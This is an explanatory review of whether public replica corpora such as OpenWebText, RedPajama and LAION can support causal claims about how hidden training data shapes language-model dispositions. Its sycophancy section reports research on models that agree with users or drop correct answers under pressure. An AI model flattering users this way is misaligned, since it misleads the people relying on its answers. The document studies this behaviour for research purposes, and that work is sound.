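# Can open replicas of training corpora support causal claims about model dispositions?

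## Hidden training data, public stand-ins and the argument that links them

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a piece of text continues. A developer trains it by running a very large collection of writing through the network and adjusting the network's internal numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. Much of what the finished model knows and does comes from that collection, so it is the natural place to look for an explanation of the model's behavior. For the best-known models, nobody outside the company can examine that collection. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes how little outsiders know about the design and training of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

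When a developer does not disclose the text used to train a model (the *hidden corpus*), researchers often substitute a public collection that they expect to resemble it (a *stand-in corpus*). They count something in the stand-in and use the count to explain the model's behaviour. The question is whether such a count can support a causal claim about the model.

### The stages of training

A corpus is a body of text, which developers measure in word-sized pieces called tokens. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens in 2020. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) puts the training sets of later, publicly documented models such as DeepSeek v3 and Qwen 3 at 14 to 36 trillion.

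Models are trained in stages that use very different text. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in web pages, books, code and archives. This produces a base model, which does not yet behave like an assistant. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) gives the example of a base model that continues a question with another question, because questions often follow questions in its training data.

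Midtraining continues the same exercise on a smaller, selected set of text. The Allen Institute for AI provides one of the fullest public records of it, because it releases its Olmo models with all their data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of midtraining aimed at mathematics, code and question answering, then another 50 or 100 billion tokens that teach the model to handle long documents. More than half of the midtraining text is synthetic, meaning it was generated for the purpose rather than collected. The developers also included instructions with answers and worked chains of reasoning to prepare the model for later training.

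Post-training then turns the base model into a finished assistant. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which is more next-token prediction, but on curated dialogues in which an assistant answers a user well. Then they train on preferences. In one version, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the language model towards answers that the second network scores highly. Another version, direct preference optimization, skips the second network and trains directly on the preferred and rejected answers. Olmo 3 adds a round of reinforcement learning, with rewards for answers that a program can check. Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. Šekrst cites about 0.6 billion tokens of fine-tuning against 4 trillion of pretraining, or roughly one token in 6,700, but someone deliberately chose all of the fine-tuning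 data.

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that developers save partway through training, so that researchers can later see when a behaviour appeared. A mixing weight is the share of the training text that comes from a given source. Without the mixing weights, an outsider can't work out from a list of sources how much of the training text came from each. For Olmo 3, the developers gathered a pool of 9 trillion tokens and drew a mix of about 6 trillion from it. To set the proportions, they trained many small models (30 million parameters each) on different mixes, fitted a statistical model that predicts test results from the proportions, and searched for the mix with the best predicted results. They also repeated the text that their quality filter rated highest, which is called upsampling. In one example from Ettinger and colleagues, the mix leaves out the bottom 40% of a topic's web pages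 and includes the top 5% seven times. A phrase found mostly in that top 5% would reach the model far more often than its count in the pool suggests, and a phrase found only in the bottom 40% would never reach it.

These choices, along with the architecture, settings, data order and random seeds, make up the training recipe.

### Which public corpora stand in for which hidden ones

Developers differ in how much they release about their models. With a closed model, researchers see only the outputs. Anyone can run an open-weight model, but König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) note in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* that even open-weight developers commonly don't disclose the pretraining mix. A few projects also publish the data, training code and checkpoints, and Michaelov and colleagues name Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM as the most open. Research on these fully open models doesn't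 need a stand-in corpus. For example, EleutherAI trained its Pythia models on a public corpus, the Pile, so researchers can take counts directly from Pythia's training data.

Whether a corpus is a stand-in depends on the model being studied. The Pile, for example, is Pythia's actual training data but only a stand-in for Claude's. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2024) has a table that pairs ten public corpora with models and uses an asterisk to mark models that did not train on the exact version in question. GPT-2 and LLaMA have asterisks, but Pythia does not. Versions matter even within a single open project. The Allen Institute built its Dolma corpus for the first OLMo models, but Olmo 3 uses a new mix called Dolma 3, so counts from the original Dolma are only stand-in evidence about Olmo 3.

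Some stand-ins are replicas, built to follow the published or inferred recipe of a particular hidden corpus. OpenWebText, the oldest of the well-known ones, imitates WebText, the corpus OpenAI built to train GPT-2. OpenAI collected the pages behind Reddit links with a score of 3 or more, up to December 2017. According to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, the company then removed duplicates and Wikipedia pages and applied cleaning rules that it never disclosed. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, then graduate students at Brown University, repeated the published steps and had to devise the rest themselves. They filtered out near-duplicates and dropped every document under 128 tokens, which left 40 gigabytes of text in about eight million documents. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports 1.2 million downloads of OpenWebText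 in one month, the most of any of the 20,000 open datasets on Hugging Face.

RedPajama does the same for Meta's first family of LLaMA language models. Meta's report describes seven data sources in about a paragraph each. In *RedPajama*, Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024) call their 1.2 trillion tokens a "best-effort reproduction" and list what they had to guess. For instance, Meta used five snapshots of Common Crawl, a public web archive, from 2017 to 2020 but did not say which, so the RedPajama team picked five from 2019 to 2023. Meta also filtered pages with a classifier it did not describe in detail, so the team trained its own.

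The third familiar replica is of image data. OpenAI trained CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, on 400 million private image-text pairs. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports that OpenAI looked for pairs whose text matched one of about 500,000 queries and took at most 20,000 per query to keep the subjects balanced. The public LAION datasets resemble that collection in scale and purpose more than in method. For *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) took images and their captions from Common Crawl and kept the pairs that CLIP itself scored as a good match, which removed about 90% of the candidates. LAION is therefore a replica only in a loose sense, and how closely any of the three replicas matches its original needs to be measured.

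Other stand-ins are large public corpora that don't copy any particular hidden one. C4 and FineWeb consist of filtered web pages. The Pile and Dolma mix web text with research papers, code, books and other material; *Dolma* (2024) describes three trillion tokens of English. Researchers use these corpora because they are large, searchable and roughly similar to what a company would use. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) compares how often models produce certain stylistic features with how often those features occur in training text. For models with secret training data, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, it uses a sample of the Pile as a "practical proxy". Claude Haiku produces bullet points at nearly 140 times their rate in that sample. But the Pile dates from 2020 and, as Šekrst observes, predates the spread of chatbot transcripts. If the hidden corpus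 contains a lot of text formatted like chatbot output, the true ratio is smaller, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell by how much.

Finally, a public stand-in can be a single component of a corpus. Books3, a large collection of books, was in both the Pile and LLaMA's training data. Legal complaints led to its removal from public hosting, and Weber and colleagues took it out of RedPajama. The copy of RedPajama that Elazar and colleagues analysed still had it, so two searches of RedPajama may cover different text. A component known to be in a hidden corpus is useful on its own, and researchers later used Books3 as a natural experiment on memorization.

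### Dispositions

A disposition is a model's tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions. It differs from knowledge, such as knowing that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and from ability, such as correctly adding two long numbers that never appeared together in its training data. A model that praises a user's bad poem shows a disposition to flatter, even though it may have the knowledge to list the poem's faults when someone asks for a harsh review.

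Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, call such tendencies propensities and give the contrast with ability a mathematical form. In the standard model of test-taking, the chance of success on a task is

*P* = σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*)),

where *θ* is the ability of the test-taker, *b* the difficulty of the task, *a* the steepness of the curve, and σ a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For a propensity they multiply two such curves:

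*P* ∝ σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*ₗ)) · σ(*a*(*b*ᵤ − *θ*)).

Now *θ* is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only if *θ* falls between a lower limit *b*ₗ and an upper limit *b*ᵤ. One example is a system that prefers red and must choose the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight preference for red is enough to make it choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference will. The researchers kept their test questions easy so that a wrong answer would point to a preference rather than a lack of skill.

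For a fact such as the capital of Australia, it is fairly clear that a researcher should count the passages in a corpus that mention both the country and the city. There is no comparable set of passages for a disposition such as flattery, because praise of a poem on a web forum might be flattery or might be deserved. Any explanation of a disposition by a count therefore depends on a contestable choice about which passages to include.

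### The argument in five premises

Suppose someone claims that model *M* does *X* because its training data contains a lot of *Y*. For example, they might claim that an assistant flatters users because its developers trained it on a lot of flattering text. If *M*'s corpus is hidden and the evidence comes from a stand-in, the claim depends on five premises.

1. **Resemblance.** The stand-in corpus matches *M*'s hidden corpus in how much *Y* it contains.
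2. **Association.** *X* goes with *Y*. Models with more *Y* in their data do more of *X*, or a single model does more of *X* on subjects where its data has more *Y*.
3. **No confounding.** No third factor affects both the amount of *Y* and the behaviour *X*, and so links them without either causing the other.
4. **Survival.** The effect of *Y* outlasts post-training and is still present in the finished assistant.
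5. **Transfer.** An effect found in one model also holds for *M*.

The resemblance between a public stand-in and the hidden corpus isn't obviously the weakest point in the argument, though people tend to focus on it, probably because it is the easiest gap to see. If a company's corpus leaked, resemblance would no longer be a worry, but the objections about confounding and survival would remain.

König and colleagues single out calendar time as a prominent confounder in comparisons between published models. Newer models differ from older ones in architecture, data and much else, so anything that has become more common over the years will seem related to how recent models behave. This could easily happen with flattery. Recent web text contains more chatbot output, some of it flattering, and developers of recent models may also have trained harder on user preferences. Flattery in web text and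 flattery by models would then rise together even if the text had no effect on the models. König and colleagues add that researchers cannot test for such a problem with observational data alone and need an experiment or prior knowledge of how the data came about.

In some documented cases, a model's disposition seems to come from post-training data rather than the pretraining corpus. Šekrst searched the pretraining and post-training data of Pythia and OLMo 2 for the standard wording chatbots use to deny being conscious. It was almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the small set of example dialogues, so a web corpus would have been the wrong place to look for the origin of that disposition. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports that Tülu 3, an assistant with public post-training data, tends to produce unrequested computer code when a user writes in very formal language. The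 word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in that data, and 85% of those occurrences come from a single coding dataset. This count comes from the right corpus, but it doesn't rule out confounding.

Behaviour learned in pretraining can persist through post-training. When Šekrst gave the tuned models their task without the formatting markers that signal whose turn it is to speak, they largely reverted to the behaviour of their base models. The models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and a large commercial assistant may keep its post-trained behaviour more reliably. Still, the result means that the effect of pretraining has to survive under the conditions in which people actually use *M*. In a closed product, *X* may also come from hidden instructions or output filters rather than from training, which Michaelov and colleagues call the credit assignment problem.

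Researchers can avoid part of the argument by training an open model twice, once with more *Y* in its data and once with less, and comparing the results. If nothing else differs between the runs, and the resulting models differ by more than chance variation would produce, the extra *Y* caused the difference. This experiment replaces the premises of association and no confounding. The argument still needs resemblance, because *M*'s hidden corpus must contain the same kind of *Y*, and survival, unless the researchers post-train their models too. It also depends much more on transfer, because the experimental model is usually far smaller than *M* and follows a different recipe. König and colleagues cite cases in which conclusions about the best training data flipped when other training settings changed. They also stress that small-scale experiments cannot by themselves show that a result holds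 at a larger scale, which has to be checked by training larger models. For a closed model, only its developer can run that check on the actual recipe.

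## What it means to say that training data caused a disposition

A comparison between two training runs also gives the causal claim an exact definition. König and colleagues borrow it from the potential outcomes framework in statistics, where an effect is the difference between what happens with a treatment and what would have happened without it. For a change to a training recipe they write

τ(*a*, *y*; *ψ*) = E[*y*(*a*) | *ψ*] − E[*y*(∅) | *ψ*].

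Here *ψ* is the training recipe, and the treatment *a* is a change to it, such as removing flattering forum posts. The outcome *y* is whatever the researcher measures in the finished model, such as the share of test conversations in which it praises bad work. (This lowercase *y* measures the behaviour *X* from the five premises and is unrelated to the text *Y*.) *y*(*a*) is the outcome if the developer makes the change, and *y*(∅) is the outcome if the developer doesn't. E is the average over repeated runs, and "| *ψ*" means that the rest of the recipe stays the same. If the original recipe produces models that flatter in 30% of conversations on average, and the recipe without the posts produces models that flatter in 22%, then τ is −8 percentage points.

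The formula needs an average because training is partly random. The recipe includes the random seeds, but experimenters usually vary them and average the results. This average can hide large differences between runs. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), repeated runs of one fine-tuning recipe differ only in the seed, yet almost none of the resulting models score near the mean. So an effect of −8 points might mean that the model from every run flatters a little less, or that the models from one run in three flatter 24 points less and the others don't change.

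For a closed model, outsiders can measure one draw of *y*(∅), the released model, but none of *y*(*a*). *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) applies the same framework to stages of training and makes the general point that only one of the two outcomes can ever be observed for a given model. Any evidence about the effect therefore depends on an estimate of *y*(*a*).

### Removal, addition and source

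"The model flatters because of *Y*" can mean at least three things: that the model would flatter less if the developer had left *Y* out (removal), that a model trained without *Y* would flatter more if the developer added it (addition), or that this particular model learned to flatter from *Y* (source). A developer deciding whether to filter a corpus needs to know about removal, while one deciding whether to license a collection of chat logs needs to know about addition. People who want to explain the flattery or assign blame for it usually have the source in mind.

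Removal and addition are both treatment effects, but removal starts from a recipe with *Y* and addition from one without it, and the two effects can differ in size. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, work out the relation for yes-or-no traits. Let *p*₁ be the share of models with *Y* that flatter and *p*₀ the share of models without *Y* that flatter, and assume there is no confounding. If a model has *Y* and flatters, the probability that it would not have flattered without *Y* is at least (*p*₁ − *p*₀)/*p*₁. If a model lacks *Y* and doesn't flatter, the probability that it would have flattered with *Y* is at least (*p*₁ − *p*₀)/(1 − *p*₀). When *p*₁ is 60% and *p*₀ is 20%, the minimum is 67% for removal and 50% for addition. These minimums are exact only if *Y* never prevents a model from flattering. With confounding, the frequencies alone put no limit on either probability.

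The source question is about a single case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) distinguishes such "token" claims, that one event caused another, from "type" claims like "smoking causes cancer". A treatment effect doesn't settle a token claim, and the clearest example is overdetermination, where more than one cause is enough to produce the result. Suppose flattering web text and flattering example dialogues are each enough to make a model flatter:

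| Flattering text in the recipe | Conversations with flattery |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Web text only | 40% |
| Example dialogues only | 40% |
| Both | 40% |

A researcher who starts from the recipe with both the web text and the dialogues will measure an effect of zero from removing either one alone, and −35 points from removing both. A colleague who starts from the recipe with neither will measure +35 points from adding the web text. Their results are consistent because they estimated different effects.

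The philosopher David Lewis held that an earlier event is a cause of a later one if the later one would not have happened without it. He also held that an event can have a cause it didn't depend on. If several assassins shoot a victim at the same moment, and any one of the shots would have been fatal, the death doesn't depend on any single shot. Lewis thought our judgements about what counts as a cause in such cases were too unclear to test a theory of causation. Cases of preemption are easier to judge. If one assassin fires, and a second who would otherwise have killed the victim sees this and holds back, the first assassin's shot caused the death even though the victim would have died without it.

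Training could easily produce preemption, because web text comes before example dialogues. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that, under the standard training loss, the adjustment a token causes shrinks towards zero as the model becomes confident of predicting it. A base model that already expects a flattering reply would therefore learn little more flattery from the dialogues. The web text would be the source, but removing it might change nothing, because the model would then learn flattery from the dialogues instead.

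Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, warns that researchers who disable parts of a network one at a time will systematically miss causes that have a duplicate. Removing documents one at a time should have the same problem, since large corpora contain many near-duplicates. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024) reports that the larger a training set is, the less a generated sample depends on any single item. Researchers can catch duplicated causes by removing candidate sources together as well as separately, but ten candidates have 1,024 possible combinations, and each needs at least one training run.

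### What takes the place of the removed text

A claim about the effect of removing training data is incomplete until it specifies what the model trains on instead. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) notes that removing a cause means changing the value of a variable, whereas deleting the variable would create a different system. In a training run, the variable is the content of certain stretches of text. If no other text replaces that content, the run gets shorter, which is also a change.

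Suppose flattering replies to amateur poems make up 2% of a corpus. A developer could test their effect with four different treatments: remove them and train on 2% less text, replace them with more of everything else, replace them with harsh reviews, or keep each poem and rewrite the reply as honest criticism. Adding harsh reviews might reduce flattery even if the original replies had no effect. Removing whole threads would also remove the poems, and a model trained on fewer bad poems may be worse at recognizing one. Rewriting the replies comes closest to isolating the effect of the flattery. *Rewriting History* (2025) similarly defines the effect of a property of training data as the change in behaviour that follows a controlled edit to the data.

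The choice matters more for larger categories. If a developer removes a source with share *w* and keeps the run the same length, every other source grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *w*). The factor is about 1.02 for the poem replies. If web text makes up 80% of a corpus, removing it gives a factor of 5, and the resulting model, trained on books and code, differs from the original in nearly every respect. So the claim that a model flatters because of web text only makes sense in comparison with other web text, such as the same pages with the flattery edited out.

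Additions have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) ran ten experiments inside one training run, and the inserted texts replaced some of the original pretraining text. It therefore measured the effect of the new text minus the effect of the text it replaced. The replaced text probably mattered little here. The experiments changed only 1.8% of the tokens, and the model's accuracy on unrelated questions was 55.15%, against 55.51% for the unmodified model.

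### Four kinds of validity and three cheap substitutes

In the ideal experiment, researchers train many models at full size, with and without the treatment, and compare the averages. Nobody can afford that for the largest models. König and colleagues judge the cheaper alternatives by four kinds of validity, which they adapt from the social sciences. Here, β̂ is the estimate a study produces, and β is the estimate it would produce with unlimited data.

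- Statistical validity means that β̂ is close to β, so the result is more than noise.
- Internal validity means that β equals τ, so the association is causal.
- External validity means that the effect for the recipe under study is the same as the effect for the recipe in question.
- Construct validity means that the treatment and outcome in the study are the ones the researcher wanted to know about, or at least have the same effect.

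One inexpensive substitute is to experiment on a proxy model, which follows a scaled-down version of the training recipe. This can work very well for predicting training loss. König and colleagues cite a developer who predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. But researchers can't study a behaviour in a proxy that is too small to show it. Researchers can also use a proxy for the treatment. Many privacy researchers fine-tune a finished model repeatedly on private text instead of including that text in pretraining. König and colleagues argue that this overestimates leakage, because models tend to forget what they saw early in a single pass through the data. A researcher who fine-tunes a small model on flattering text and then draws conclusions about pretraining runs a similar risk.

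A second substitute is to compare models that already exist. The main danger is confounding, and researchers can adjust only for confounders they have measured, for example with the backdoor formula. Selection bias is another problem. Some companies test many private variants and publish the best score, so a high published score partly reflects how many variants the company tested. Even without these problems, the treatment has to vary between models. If every published model was trained on plenty of flattering web text, comparing them can't show what a model trained without it would do.

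Researchers can also work within a single training run. They can compare the model's behaviour on documents it was trained on with its behaviour on documents left out of training, as a trial compares treated and untreated patients. Or they can use theory to calculate the outcome they did not observe. Influence functions, for example, estimate the effect of giving one document slightly less weight.

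| Substitute | Main threat | Further concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy model | External: the effect may change with size or recipe | Behaviours that appear only in large models |
| Proxy treatment or outcome | Construct: the study may measure a different effect | Several proxies in one study add up their threats |
| Comparison of existing models | Internal: confounding and selection bias | Few documented models; effects differ between families |
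| Comparison within one run | Internal: interference between documents | An average over documents may not hold for any one of them |
| Theoretical control within one run | Internal: interference again | The approximations may fail for large networks |

### Interference between documents

Researchers running a drug trial normally assume that one patient's pill has no effect on another patient. König and colleagues write this as *y*ᵢ(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) = *y*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ), meaning that the outcome for unit *i* depends only on its own treatment. This assumption is harder to defend for documents in a training run. Training on each document adjusts the same weights, so it changes the network that processes the next one.

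Bordt and Pawelczyk tested for interference between experiments by taking a partly trained model, training it a little further on the material for one experiment, and measuring the outcomes of all the others. They found clear interference between benchmarks. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge set by 6.2 percentage points. They detected no interactions among their own ten experiments, but those experiments concerned quite separate things, such as invented facts and secret trigger phrases. They advise caution when two experiments target similar behaviours.

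Single-run designs seem poorly suited to studying dispositions, because a disposition is a tendency that shows up across many topics. Suppose a developer leaves flattering replies in the poetry threads and edits them out of the cookery threads. The finished model flatters poets in 50% of conversations and cooks in 45%, so the within-run comparison gives an effect of 5 points. But if a model trained with no flattering threads would flatter both groups in 20% of conversations, the poetry threads raised flattery by 30 points for poets and 25 for cooks. The within-run comparison measures only the difference between those two increases, which shrinks toward zero as the disposition generalizes better.

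### A claim about sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. One example of a causal claim about this disposition is that a closed assistant is sycophantic because web text is sycophantic.

Construct validity is already a problem, because researchers' measures of sycophancy disagree. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three benchmarks to test three small open models at each stage of training. Between the base model and the final assistant, Olmo 3's rate of agreement with users' opinions rose from 72% to 94%, but its rate of abandoning a correct answer under pressure fell from 78% to 68%. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate two behaviours across 13 checkpoints. Every base model deferred to claims in the prompt. Dropping a stated answer when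 the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every post-trained one. This is hard to reconcile with the 78% rate for Olmo 3's base model. The most likely reason is that base models aren't built for conversation, so a changed answer might be capitulation or a fresh guess, and how it is classified depends on the prompts and scoring rules.

Agreement can be the right response. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim calls for correction or resistance. The same distinction applies to any count of agreeable replies in web text.

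Yang and colleagues have only one series of checkpoints per model, so their error bars cover the sample of test answers but don't measure how much a second training run would differ. Preference training raised Olmo 3's scores by 2 to 4 points, a change small enough that it might not appear in a second run. In *The Free-Recipe Limit* (2026), the largest difference between fine-tuning recipes was 0.062, which seemed big enough to detect with three seeds, but two further runs of the same comparison gave +0.010 and −0.015. The rises of 20 points or more that Yang and colleagues found after fine-tuning on one benchmark are much more likely to recur.

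The claim is weakest on internal validity. Many researchers had blamed preference training for sycophancy. Yang and colleagues found that models had at least 92% of their post-preference score before that stage began. This is good evidence that preference training isn't the main cause in these three models, but little evidence that flattering web text is. A base model may agree with a user's stated opinion simply because writing tends to stay consistent with itself, in which case the relevant property of web text would be its coherence. Early sycophancy also didn't simply persist. In SmolLM3, the rate of giving in to pressure fell from 66% in the base model to 25% after midtraining, then rose to 53% after fine-tuning.

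Yang and colleagues also scored samples of training text by how strongly they activated a direction inside the network linked to sycophancy. In all three model families, pretraining text scored below average and fine-tuning data scored above average. For Llama 3.1, they used a stand-in corpus because Meta has not released the model's pretraining data. This is weak evidence against the claim, since most web pages aren't replies to a user and might score low for that reason alone.

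Other sources could also explain a disposition. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) trained models to prefer one teacher model's answers over another's. The students' sycophancy closely tracked the ratio between the two teachers' rates of sycophancy, even though the data was neutral and a search for flattery in it would have found none. Some of the cause may also lie outside training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models.

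Yang and colleagues tested models with only 3 to 8 billion parameters, which bears on external validity, the premise of transfer. These models also aren't independent of closed ones, because much of their fine-tuning data came from commercial assistants that had already gone through preference training. That stage may have shaped the open models indirectly.

These studies support only the weaker claim that some forms of deference are present in several small open models before post-training starts. None of them removed flattering web text and trained again, as the removal version of the claim would require.

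König and colleagues think this kind of difficulty is general. They say there is "no free lunch": every substitute for the ideal experiment depends on assumptions, some of them untestable, and a study can fail if they are false. They still recommend using several substitutes in parallel and checking some results with the full experiment. Over time, a field can also learn which assumptions tend to hold for which outcomes. But agreement between methods adds much support only if the methods have different weaknesses. A small-model experiment and a comparison of published models could both wrongly support the claim about web text if they used the same benchmark and it counted justified agreement as sycophancy.

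## Does the stand-in match the hidden corpus?

Yang and colleagues had to score a public corpus in place of Llama 3.1's pretraining text, so their result applies to Llama only if the two corpora are alike in the relevant way. The premise of resemblance holds if the stand-in has about as much *Y* as the hidden corpus or, in a comparison across subjects, if the subjects with more *Y* in one also have more in the other. The corpora don't need to share documents. The same corpus can therefore be a good stand-in for some counts but not others.

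### What a public corpus leaves out

Some of the text in a hidden corpus may never have been on the open web. A company can license archives from publishers, commission new writing, use its customers' conversations or generate text with its own models. Outsiders rarely learn how much of the corpus comes from these sources. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on a language model trained on about 12.5 trillion tokens, names the public NVIDIA datasets that supply about 70% of the text and notes that its list isn't exhaustive. The other 30% is almost 4 trillion tokens, more than all of Dolma, and these developers disclose a lot by industry standards.

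Estimating a model's exposure to a phrase from a count also requires the right mixing weights. RedPajama contains 24 billion tokens of Wikipedia, about 2% of its total (Weber and colleagues). *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) quotes Meta's own figure for LLaMA as 4.5%. A researcher who counts a phrase from Wikipedia in RedPajama and treats every token alike will underestimate LLaMA's exposure to it by more than half. Books have the same problem. This error is easy to fix for LLaMA because Meta published its mixing weights, but a closed model has no published weights to use for the correction.

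The dataset weights may also change during training. The Motif 3 developers started with 19 datasets and changed the proportions as training went on, so no single set of proportions describes what the model saw at each stage. A count also ignores order, which matters because models tend to forget what they saw early in a single pass.

Filters and deduplication change the counts too. Elazar and colleagues found that more than 60% of the documents in the Pile are duplicates, which they attribute to its builders repeating some sources on purpose. A developer who used the same sources but removed duplicates would train the model on far fewer copies of some pages.

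Since mid-2023, many websites have used a file called robots.txt to ask AI companies' crawlers to stay away. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of honoring these requests. They took FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, and removed every document from sites that blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025. This removed 8% of the tokens and barely changed the mix of topics and formats, with slightly less news and science and slightly more personal blogging.

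They then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from each version. The model trained on the full corpus averaged 42.5 on ten general benchmarks, and the one trained on the filtered corpus averaged 42.8. A third model, trained after they also removed 1,158 news publishers (another 4% of the tokens), averaged 42.6. One reason removing the publishers made little difference is that other sites republish news, so blocking a newspaper doesn't remove all of its articles.

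Fan and colleagues did find some gaps. The model trained on filtered text was worse at facts from tables and lists, and at spotting claims altered to mislead. In a separate test, they added the blocked medical sites back while continuing to train a model that had already seen 1.6 trillion tokens. Accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, rose from 61.4% to 63.0%. At a smaller scale, it had fallen from 57.4% to 57.0%. With one model per condition, it is hard to say how much of this is noise. On one of the ten general benchmarks, the model trained on filtered text scored more than 5 points higher, which is probably luck.

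None of these benchmarks measures a disposition, so the study doesn't show whether losing newspapers and medical publishers changes how a model behaves. For a closed model, outsiders also don't know whether an old public crawl contains too much or too little of this text. The company may have respected the opt-outs, or it may have licensed the articles and trained on them several times. The legal position of the public corpora also keeps changing. Langlais and colleagues cite an estimate that websites' terms of service now restrict crawling for 45% of C4. They also list datasets that hosts or developers have withdrawn, sometimes suddenly, which makes earlier studies impossible to repeat.

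### Replicas and their originals

OpenWebText imitates OpenAI's WebText, and *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) compared the two. A search for near-identical documents found an overlap of about 29%. An automatic toxicity score flagged 2.1% of documents in OpenWebText and 4.3% in WebText.

WebText had twice the rate of toxic documents that OpenWebText had, even though OpenAI had used a blocklist of offensive Reddit communities and OpenWebText was built without one. That seems to me a serious warning about replicas, since the recipe was fairly simple to copy and a behaviourally relevant statistic was still off by a factor of two.

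RedPajama can't be compared this way without Meta's corpus, so Weber and colleagues compared models instead. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of RedPajama and tested it against LLaMA at the same size. It scored 4.1 points lower than LLaMA on HELM, a suite of 16 tasks. The two models' averages on eight other tasks were nearly equal, at 68.82% and 68.81%, but their scores on some of those tasks differed widely. The RedPajama model scored 69% on the easier set of school science questions and LLaMA scored 53%, while LLaMA led by about 6 points on two tests of common sense.

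Weber and colleagues think that differences in the data explain part of the gap on HELM. They also had to train on older hardware, with less precise arithmetic and a lower learning rate, and they can't tell from their results how much each factor contributed.

The evidence on LAION is weaker still. Outsiders can only compare models trained on LAION with models trained on OpenAI's collection, and even close agreement would be hard to interpret because LAION's image-text pairs were selected using CLIP. The two collections probably also differ in balance. OpenAI capped the number of pairs per query, whereas Elazar and colleagues found that about half the documents in LAION's English subset are duplicates and that a single shopping platform supplies about 6% of the subset.

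Similar benchmark scores are poor evidence of similar training text, because models trained on many different corpora can pass the same tests. Fan and colleagues knew exactly how their corpora differed, yet the benchmark averages were the same. Langlais and colleagues found that less than 2% of pages overlapped between Common Corpus and the top 1,000 web domains in FineWeb, yet two small models trained on Common Corpus perform about as well as others of their size.

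### How far public corpora differ from one another

Large public corpora differ too much in toxicity for us to assume that a hidden one resembles them. Elazar and colleagues ran a toxicity classifier over each corpus and searched it for terms from a taxonomy of offensive language. The table gives the share of documents each method flagged.

| Corpus | Classifier | Taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | 16.5% | 13.8% |
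| C4 | 5.8% | 0.01% |
| The Pile | 8.3% | 7.7% |
| RedPajama | 10.3% | 7.9% |
| peS2o (academic papers) | 9.6% | 17.0% |

C4 has almost no documents with listed terms because its builders removed pages containing blocklisted words, but the classifier still flags nearly 6% of it. A collection of academic papers is the most toxic corpus here by the taxonomy, possibly only because papers are long (over 5,000 tokens on average, against about 1,000 for a page in OpenWebText) and so have more chances to contain a listed term.

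The measured toxicity of a corpus also depends on the method. Gehman and colleagues put OpenWebText's toxic share at 2.1%, while Elazar and colleagues put it at 16.5%. That gap is larger than any between two corpora in the classifier column. A researcher who compares rates from two papers could easily mistake a difference in classifiers for a difference in text.

The corpora also differ in contamination, meaning how many benchmark test questions they contain. Elazar and colleagues found contamination for the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of pronoun resolution, and for parts of two standard suites of language tests. One corpus may include more of a test than the other, which is another reason to distrust benchmark comparisons between a replica and its original.

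### What measurement error does to an estimate

Suppose a model flatters users more on subjects where its training data has more flattering text. Let *h* be the logarithm, to base 10, of the amount of such text on a subject in the hidden corpus, and *y* the model's flattery score on that subject. Assume the true relation is

*y* = 0.50 *h* + noise,

so that ten times as much text raises the score by half a point. The researcher can't see *h* and uses the log count from a stand-in, *s* = *h* + *u*, where *u* is the error. If *u* is random and unrelated to both *h* and the noise, the estimated slope tends towards

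0.50 × Var(*h*) / (Var(*h*) + Var(*u*)).

When the error has half the variance of the true log counts, the estimate is 0.50 × 1/1.5, or about 0.33. Statisticians call this attenuation. Adding subjects doesn't help, because the estimate still converges on 0.33. A weak association in a stand-in is therefore compatible with a fairly strong one in the hidden corpus.

An error that is the same for every subject doesn't change the slope. For example, if the stand-in has half as much flattering text on every subject as the hidden corpus, every *s* falls by 0.3. But that error would double a ratio like the one Mahapatra reports for bullet points.

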